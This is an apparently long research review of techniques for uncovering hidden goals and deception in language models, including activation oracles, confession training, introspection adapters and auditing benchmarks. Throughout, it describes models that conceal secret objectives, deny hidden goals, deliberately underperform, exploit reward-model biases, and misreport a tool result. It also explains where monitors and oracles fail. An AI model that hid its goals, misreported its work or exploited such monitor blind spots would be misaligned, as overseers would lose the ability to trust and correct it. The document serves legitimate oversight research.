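Descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the source text. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulation. They found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

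A verbalizer's broad claims about a text's subject, such as that it concerns the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than its claims about names, such as that it mentions a king named Jungjong. Supposed quotations from the text were less reliable still. Most of the false claims were nonetheless related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

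The researchers ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text. Claims in the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in descriptions of earlier tokens. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and had the reconstructor rebuild the activation from the remaining text. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

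These patterns come from claims that a reader can check against the text. Nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about what a model intends or suspects, the kind an overseer needs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

The researchers did this in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation. The user gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and was relying on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned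 to deceive the user. Using a separate technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, they confirmed that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and had given this more weight than the tool's result. The technique could not show whether the model had intended to deceive anyone.

Training can also reduce the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their autoencoders for 50 more rounds, with an added reward for claims that a judge model could verify and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not get meaningfully worse. But when they used the judge from the start of training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, heavily qualified descriptions, which are harder to prove wrong. The judge also can't check claims about the model's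 intentions, so it isn't clear that this training makes those claims more reliable.

### How confident an oracle should be

Activation oracles make mistakes too, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often give an answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues found stated confidence useless for spotting these mistakes, using 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles. With 20 possible secret words, an oracle that received no activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

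The table compares free-text answers with "forced choice", the researchers' term for scoring each of the 20 words directly. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. "Agreement" is the share of 20 sampled answers that name the same word.

| Model examined | Correct in free text | Correct in forced choice | AUROC of stated number | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of forced choice |
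|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An overseer also needs to know whether "80% confident" means right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 to 78 percentage points for the stated number, 6 to 18 for agreement, and 8 to 13 for forced choice.

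The oracles evidently had more information than their free-text answers contained. When a free-text answer was wrong, forced choice still identified the secret word in a third to a half of cases. Even when none of the twenty sampled answers contained the word, forced choice succeeded about a quarter of the time. A vague answer from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain nothing of interest.

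An overseer looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates, though. The best tested option is then agreement between samples, because it needs neither a list nor labelled examples. The overseer must also choose which layer to read. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle's accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the network but only 6% with those from halfway.

### Oracles that miss the secret they were trained on

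Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can make it worse at finding that model's secret. They made Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each. For comparison, they trained another on activations from the original model, which had no secret. All the oracles started from the original model and had the same questions and training procedure, so they differed only in which model's activations they received.

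The effect was largest for models fine-tuned only on giving hints. The oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Counting closely associated words as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. For models that had also learned to refuse direct requests for the secret, every oracle was less accurate and the differences between oracles were smaller.

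The blind spot was specific to the word. When the researchers gave one model two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

Information about the secret word still reached the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the word far more often than the one in five expected by chance, but the oracle did not give the right answer. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the effects of oracle training from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23, around the middle of the network, did the most to restore the missing word.

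Their experiments show where the failure occurs but don't fully explain it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in the activations throughout training but was never the answer to a training question. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore an ordinary model's hidden goal, because that goal might also affect activations in many unrelated conversations. The evidence so far comes from five words and one base model.

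An overseer could avoid the problem by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model, from before it acquired the secret. But if the model developed a hidden goal gradually during ordinary training, the overseer may not know which version is early enough. Comparing the answers of oracles trained on several versions could then help, since one oracle might mention something that another had learned to omit.

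## Training a model to report on itself

An overseer could train a model to describe itself instead of training an oracle to read its activations, since the model already uses whatever beliefs and goals it has. As with oracles, nobody knows the right answers for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore create cases where they know the right self-description, train the model on them, and test whether its reports stay accurate on different kinds of cases.

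What the model learns depends on where the known answers come from. A model may describe itself falsely because it is concealing something it could report, or because it can't describe itself accurately. Training it to admit mistakes mainly addresses concealment. Training it to describe its habits or predict its own behaviour might also improve its self-knowledge.

### Admitting deliberate mistakes

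*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) took its known answers from high-school general knowledge. Its method, self-report fine-tuning, used 385 questions, each appearing in two short training conversations. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when the user asks whether its answer was true, says it was. In the other, it gives a wrong answer and then admits the answer was false. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them.

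They then tested the model on tasks of 20 to 150 turns that were unrelated to general knowledge. In the system prompt, they gave it a secret objective to pursue alongside the user's task and told it never to reveal this. For example, when booking flights for conference visitors, it had to use only American Airlines, even though other airlines were far cheaper. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals. They also asked this after control tasks with no secret objective.

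The score for the answers was F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are correct) and recall (the share of secret objectives the model admits). A model that admitted 19 of 20 secret objectives and made no false admissions would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden goal. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

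Training GPT-4.1 to make the mistakes as well as admit them mattered. When it was trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already in the conversation, the follow-up questions recovered nothing on any task.

Another variation separated what the model believed from what was true. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to call that answer false, which was correct, and another to call it true, which the model apparently believed. The first version mostly lost the ability to admit hidden objectives, while the second kept much of it. Developers may therefore undo the effect they want if they train a model to call its answers false when it sincerely believes them.

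The test was easier than finding a goal that a model acquired in training, because the secret objective was in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives almost as well when it was asked about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, where it could read the objectives in the prompt but had not pursued them. Confessing also meant disobeying the prompt, and the fine-tuning had made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the reduced obedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

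Sometimes an overseer can get the same information without training the model. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed every detail of its objective when the researchers wrote the start of its reply. But when the prompt also supplied an innocent objective as a cover story, this technique recovered 40% to 48% less on three of the four tasks. Self-report fine-tuning remained effective despite the cover story on three of the four tasks.

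### A separate reward for confessing

Self-report fine-tuning depends on researchers knowing in advance which answers are wrong. In OpenAI's confessions method, a judge model assesses the answers afterwards. The model being trained does its task, then writes a report. According to Quartz, the report lists every explicit and implicit instruction, states whether the model followed each one, and flags any invented facts or rule-breaking. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness, and a confession does not lower the reward for the task. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

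The rewards for the task and for honest reporting have to be separate, because otherwise training can favour denial. Suppose, with invented figures, that cheating earns 1 on the task, a report judged honest earns another 1, and the judge misses 40% of false denials. If the model lost its task reward by confessing, cheating and then confessing would earn 1 in total, while cheating and then denying it would earn 1.4 on average. With separate rewards, confessing earns 2 and denying still earns 1.4.

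According to the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 was much more likely to confess after this training in situations that tempt a model to invent obscure facts or cheat on impossible problems. Quartz, citing OpenAI, reports that the model failed to confess in about 4.4% of the cases where it broke the rules.

The method still depends on what the judge can verify. In the vault, a judge that saw only the tampered footage would accept the report "I broke no rules" and might reject an honest confession as false, so training would again reward evaluator simulation. OpenAI argues that confessions are easier to judge than answers, because checking one admitted fault takes less work than finding every fault. The more serious and intentional the misbehaviour, the easier it should be for the model to provide convincing evidence of it. This helps if the model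 is inclined to confess, but the model gets just as much reward for a denial that the judge cannot refute.

OpenAI also found that failures to confess came more often from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour. Rewarding honesty does little to prevent failures caused by confusion, because a model that has misunderstood an instruction may sincerely report having followed it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another concern, that both methods retrain the weights the model uses for its normal work and so could in theory make it worse at that work. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they prompted their model to reason step by step. The alternative is to put the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach or remove, and to use it only during audits.

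### One adapter for hundreds of models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used adapters to get models to report habits that do not appear in the prompt. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories, each with a known behaviour. One mentions tidal pools in any context, another downplays fire risks, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. For most experiments, every model started from Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a single introspection adapter that, when attached to any of these models, should make it describe its own habit.

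At each training step, they attach the introspection adapter to several of the models and ask general questions, such as whether the model behaves unusually on certain prompts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct description, averaged over models and questions. Training reduces this loss by changing only the introspection adapter, while the weights that produce the habits stay fixed. The same question has a different right answer for each model, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one description and has to draw on whatever differs between the models.

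After this stage, the adapter often reported habits that a model didn't have. To correct this, the researchers had it describe models they had held back, and a judge model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with others that scored at least 2 points lower, and added pairs that matched the true description with descriptions of unrelated habits. They then trained the adapter on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better description relative to the worse one. This substantially improved accuracy, particularly on unfamiliar models.

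The main test used *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had learned not to confess. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool (one that uses the model's internals). The investigator made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so false reports barely lower this score.

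False reports remain the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the habits from training, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of its answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% on models with other faults. Such an answer is about twice as likely from an underperforming model, so a single one would raise an overseer's estimate that a model is underperforming from, say, 10% to only 19%. The adapter also got the details wrong, often describing passwords and subjects from its training examples. Still, ten earlier methods had failed to identify these two models reliably, and an overseer can ask many questions.

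The adapter was better at reporting individual biases than the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model whose makers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. The model had 52 biases. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. The adapter had been trained to report only one behaviour per model.

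The result was similar for nine models that answer harmful requests written in code. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the models' willingness to comply in 57.8% of runs, and did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports never mentioned the codes.

An overseer may also want to know about behaviour that was already in the base model. To test this, the researchers trained new adapters on two base models, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With these adapters, the models reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, neither model reported it at all. The activation oracles that failed to detect a secret present throughout their training had a similar weakness, although the adapters kept some of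 their ability.

In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new habits of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Much smaller adapters also worked fairly well. One that changed only a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. This is plausible, since so few extra weights could hardly store hundreds of descriptions, but it doesn't explain how the models represent their habits.

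### An observer inside the model

The remaining design gets its answers from the model's ordinary behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the activations that produced the assistant's reply, but it answers questions in the third person. The assistant never sees these exchanges. Because the roles are separate, developers can reward the observer for accuracy alone.

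The first training stage is supervised and uses two kinds of example in equal numbers, about 50,000 in all:

- To teach prediction, the researchers sample five replies to a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes questions whose answers fit at least four of them, such as how the assistant will begin. The observer has to answer from the prompt alone.
- To teach explanation, they give the assistant a hidden trait, such as the manner of a disappointed museum educator. The observer sees the reply without the instruction that produced it and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour.

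The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. In one task, the researchers describe a change to a prompt and ask how often a certain behaviour would occur. They run the changed prompt ten times and reward the observer with 1 minus its Brier score. If the behaviour occurs about 20% of the time, predicting 30% scores 0.99 and predicting 90% scores 0.51. In the other task, the observer picks out the description of its own assistant's reply from descriptions of other models' replies. During both stages, further training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

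Three of the five tests compare the assistant's answer with the one it gives when nothing pushes it towards a different answer. In the sycophancy test, the assistant first judges who is in the wrong in a personal dispute. If it reverses this judgment after the user expresses the opposite opinion, its answer counts as sycophantic. Another test is for estimates that shift with the assistant's values. For example, the assistant might lower its estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes if a high estimate would send money to a bad cause. The third identifies wrong answers that the assistant gives only when a question has a harmful purpose. The other two tests cover cheating on coding tasks and false claims of being human or having run code. For these, other AI models judged what the assistant had done.

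The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. The same training without a separate observer, where the assistant reports on itself in the first person, gave 0.877. Fine-tuning the assistant on generic examples of honesty, which Wang and colleagues had found effective, gave 0.864. A larger model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796, and the original assistant, when asked directly, 0.776.

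Part of the observer's lead over the honesty-trained model came from the prompt. With a prompt asking for honesty, the honesty-trained model rose to 0.884 and slightly outscored the observer on sycophancy and on questions with a harmful purpose. The honesty-trained model also learned from examples produced by a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which may have lowered its scores. Li and colleagues found that admissions carried over better when the model had learned to make the mistakes itself.

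| Test | Cases | Observer | Honesty training with prompt | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Wrong answers to harmful questions | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| False claims about itself | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Estimates shifted by values | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

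The last two columns show results for larger models trained on the observer's data about Qwen. Some of the tests are too small for fine comparisons. The coding test has 20 cases of cheating and 20 innocent ones, which makes 400 pairs. If one case of cheating fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would drop by 20/400, or 0.05, which is more than the gap between the observer and honesty training.

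The observer scored worse when it reasoned before answering. The scores above come from the probabilities of its possible answers when it replies immediately. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability, its mean AUROC was 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 after, about the same as a much larger transcript reader that also reasoned (0.822). The researchers attribute the drop mostly to the answer format, because a single stated percentage is coarser than a token probability. Supervised training alone already gave about 0.90 without reasoning, so the case for adding reinforcement learning is weak so far.

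Training the observer also changed the assistant, even though the researchers tried to prevent this. When they questioned the new assistant directly about its own replies, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They don't know whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or had started to behave in ways that are easier to detect. In a sample of the training prompts, only 70% of the predictions and 34% of the explanations the observer had learned still fitted the assistant's new replies.

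### Looking inward or describing a typical model

A model could learn to give accurate reports without examining its own state. For instance, it could learn that assistants like Qwen usually give in when users push back on moral questions, and say so whenever a user pushes back. An outsider with the same data could make the same report. Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of knowing that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour.

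The same work describes a language model that only seemed to have this kind of access. The model could often correctly report its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But when prompted for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. Another model could predict the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence.

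As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, the standard test trains two models on the same data about one of them. If the model that the data describes makes better predictions than the other, it probably has information that the data does not contain. This is why the researchers trained Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super on the observer's data. These models had mean AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907, and the researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. (The table shows Inkling-Small's best run in the detailed results, which averages 0.663.)

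The comparison shows that the training data alone can't explain the observer's score, because the same data did not produce a good monitor in two other models. But both of those models also did worse than the transcript reader, which had neither this training nor access to Qwen's activations. The gap is clearest for a model's false claims about itself, such as saying that it is a real person. The transcript reader scored 0.995 on these, while the two trained outside models scored 0.627 and 0.562. Detecting such claims hardly requires access to activations, so something else must have held the two models back, perhaps a poor fit between the training format and the models. A fairer estimate of the observer's advantage would compare it with an outside model that had the same training and at least matched the untrained transcript reader.

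An outsider, Inkling-Small, did better than the observer on one test, scoring 0.851 to the observer's 0.814 on wrong answers to harmful questions.

Other studies have had mixed results. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models predicted properties of their own outputs better than other models did. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage when it trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a reply, the kind of question used in the observer's second stage. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and suggests that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is describing itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)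 concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is not reliable.

Even if a model does predict its own behaviour better than another model can, it may not be looking inward. To predict whether a user's opinion would change its answer, a model can work out what it would say with and without that opinion and compare the two. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this self-simulation. Another model can't do it as well because it would give different answers. Self-simulation may be all an overseer needs to detect sycophancy. It would help less with a belief that never affects the model's answers, and training rewards the observer only for matching visible behaviour.

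Introspection adapters leave the same question open. Because the prompts don't reveal a model's habit, the reports must depend on something in its weights. But the adapter could make the model start acting out its habit and then describe what it was about to do. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect in the strict sense.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), four models trained on their own records learned to predict their behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so a report could be accurate about the original model but wrong about the fine-tuned one. The improvement was also narrow, since training a model to state how often it behaves in a certain way did not help it predict what it would do on a particular item. Without such training, the models' self-descriptions were generic, as if learned from text about AI assistants.

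A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) did this with simple internal signals. Ordinary fine-tuning produced causal bypass, in which the report does not depend on the signal in the intended way. Intervening on the model's internals during training reduced the problem. No one has yet tested the observer this way. In the vault example, researchers would first have to find the predictor's representation of the diamond, then alter it while leaving the footage unchanged.

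## Finding out what a model is trying to achieve

Goals are harder to recover than beliefs because different goals can explain the same choices. Suppose a self-driving car and its owner both judge a trip by its speed and its number of near-misses. The owner gives speed a weight of 1 and near-misses a weight of −2, so a trip with a speed of 3 and one near-miss scores 3 − 2 = 1. The car's weights are 1 and −1, so it scores the same trip 3 − 1 = 2. Both prefer the trip to staying parked, which scores 0.

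If the car's only decision in training is whether to make a trip, and no trip has more than one near-miss for every 3 units of speed, the car always does what its owner would do, so its record doesn't show that it puts half as much weight on near-misses as its owner does. The difference appears only on a busier road, where the car makes trips that its owner would refuse.

Choices also depend on beliefs, so an overseer who is wrong about a model's estimates can be wrong about its goal too. Suppose the overseer thinks one patient has a 15% chance of illness and another has an 8% chance, and the kidney model orders a test only for the first. If the model shares those estimates, its threshold of 1/(r + 1) lies between 8% and 15%, so it treats a missed case as roughly 6 to 11 times as bad as a needless test. If its estimates are half as high, the same decisions imply that r is between 12 and 24.

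### A short test for matching values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent would act well by a human's standards, which is a narrower question than what its reward is. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, that any aligned agent would pass and any misaligned one would fail.

Some differences in reward don't matter for this purpose. Doubling both of the car's weights, for example, wouldn't change any of its choices. But a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, good or bad. Brown and colleagues therefore count an agent as exactly aligned only if every policy that is best under its own reward is also best under the human's.

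They assume that rewards are linear, meaning that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If f(A) and f(B) are the total features of two courses of action, and w is the agent's list of weights, an agent that prefers A to B must satisfy

w · (f(A) − f(B)) > 0.

Each answer thus cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

In the car example, the car and its owner both prefer a trip of (3, 1) to staying parked at (0, 0), so that choice doesn't distinguish them. They disagree about a trip of (3, 2). The owner scores it 3 − 4 = −1 and stays parked, while the car scores it 3 − 2 = +1 and goes. If an agent with weights (a, b) makes the same two choices as the owner, then 3a + b > 0 and 3a + 2b < 0. Both hold only if a is positive and a near-miss counts for 1.5 to 3 times as much as a unit of speed. The owner's ratio is 2, which would pass, but the car's is 1, which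 fails.

An agent with a ratio of 1.6 would also pass, but it would then make a trip with a speed of 9 and five near-misses, which it scores as 9 − 8 = +1 and the owner scores as 9 − 10 = −1. So whether two questions are enough depends on the choices the agent will face. For a known environment, Brown and colleagues compare the best action with every worse one in every state, turn each comparison into a cut, and discard the redundant cuts. They prove that a rational agent whose weights satisfy all the remaining cuts is exactly aligned in that environment.

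The resulting tests can be very short. In one small grid world, the human's reward is +50 for reaching a green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue one. Two questions are enough to test any rational agent. One checks that it would rather reach the green square than cross more white ones, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

Brown and colleagues built tests in a driving simulator from the preferences of a simulated human. The best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of these used only six questions, chosen from 100 stated preferences. Accuracy fell to 72% in a pilot study with preferences from real people. They also proved that two questions can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward, but the tester must be free to design the two test environments and must see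 the agent's entire policy in each.

These guarantees require an agent that consistently maximises a reward built from features it shares with the human. Brown and colleagues consider this their biggest assumption, though they note that the features can be complicated and learned by a neural network. The agent must also answer according to the reward it acts on. A tester who can only watch actions can't be certain of exact alignment, because an agent that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time. With a language model, nobody has the list of features, and the model may give the answers it expects its evaluator to want.

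### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes and check whether a single ranking explains its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

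They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, while random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of them. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

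Fitted utilities can also reveal preferences that contradict a model's own answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright.

The objection that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask the question is stronger against questionnaires than against fitted utilities. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the results of political, moral and personality questionnaires shift with the language of the prompt, the response format, and the order of questions and answer options. But the paper reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found persists after translation into seven languages, rewording, new option labels and unrelated text before the question.

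Larger changes to the elicitation method may matter more. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them, and stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for such differences, for example by reframing a choice between two treatment programmes and checking whether the model's decision changes.

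A ranking can also be stable without being a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers estimated each model's ranking, then gave it pairs of prompts for the same task. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether success would lead to an outcome near the top of the ranking or one near the bottom. Judges who did not know which prompt had produced which work found that the preferred outcomes did not improve its quality. The researchers designed the experiment to rule out simpler explanations, such as insensitive judges or tasks on which no incentive would make a difference.

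This is a serious problem for inferring goals from a utility ranking. A model that names the painting to save is still only stating what is preferable, and it can make such statements consistently without trying to bring the outcomes about. Choices of action seem to be better evidence. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes, much as the kidney model does. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

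### Working backwards from what training changed

Inverse reinforcement learning reconstructs a reward function from behaviour. With a language model, researchers usually compare its answers before and after a stage of training and look for a reward that would explain the change. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the standard training objective, which maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this objective, the best policy gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

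π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Answers that became more likely must therefore have had higher rewards. If β = 1, and training made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differed by ln 4 − ln 0.5 = ln 8, or about 2.1.

Beigi and colleagues train a separate network instead of computing these probabilities directly. The network learns to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others come from the original model, and they use its scores as the reconstructed reward. These scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher in every setting they tested. New models trained on the reconstructed reward gave better answers than models trained on the true reward about half the time, so the two groups of models were about equally good.

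They then split the reconstructed reward into features that people can interpret, and flag those that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of reward hacking, meaning answers that score well without being good. The method identified hacked answers with more than 90% precision, but it needs a collection of known hacked answers, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

The method also explains only how this stage of training changed the model's behaviour. A goal that the model already had and kept would affect both sets of answers equally, so it would not show up in the reconstructed reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and they claim only to have found one that explains the shift in behaviour.

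Earlier results call for more caution. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic language and recovered rewards that predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. They learned these rewards by comparing non-toxic answers from the trained models with toxic answers from the originals. They were likely to find a reward that penalised toxicity because they had already sorted the answers by it, but an overseer looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know what to sort by.

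*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) deals with the ambiguity more directly by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards. A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the reward depends on two features, politeness and brevity, and every answer from the trained model is one unit more polite and one unit briefer than the original model's. If the probability of preferring an answer is σ(w · d), where w is the weights on the features and d is the difference in features, then the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all predict that the trained model's answer wins 88% of the time. More pairs of the same kind cannot show which weights are right. An answer that is one unit more polite but one unit longer would help, because the three sets of weights give it an 88%, 12% and 50% chance of winning, respectively.

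Bou and colleagues added the evidence in rounds and checked that the distribution over possible rewards narrowed each time. They flagged prompts on which the plausible rewards differed. As a final check, they retrained the original model on the average inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

The narrowing can be misleading, however. To make computation easier, the approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent knowing that either politeness or brevity matters without knowing which. In the example, the estimated uncertainty about both weights could shrink while it remained unclear which one mattered.

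### The model that tried to please reward models

In all three of these studies, the researchers knew the reward they were trying to recover. An auditing game is closer to an overseer's situation, because one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and investigators who don't know the objective try to discover it. According to *AuditBench*, Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of people, and three of the teams found the objective.

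The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version made from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study claiming that all reward models share 52 biases. These range from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

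According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this model depended crucially on being able to search its training data for the documents about the study. This is a sensible way to audit a model, since developers have their own training data. But this model's makers had written the goal's rationale into the documents, and an ordinary model could acquire a goal that no document describes.

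People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents. Bricken and colleagues gave agents a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a list of features. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when it did not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search that data.

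### What helps an investigating agent

AuditBench tests investigators on 56 models instead of one. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that show it, and others from documents that describe it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. One method trains the model on confessions rewritten to reveal nothing, and the other also penalises the original confessions. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of preventing confession.

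The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows how often one of its ten final guesses was right. In the first three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the technique and returned all the results.

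| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

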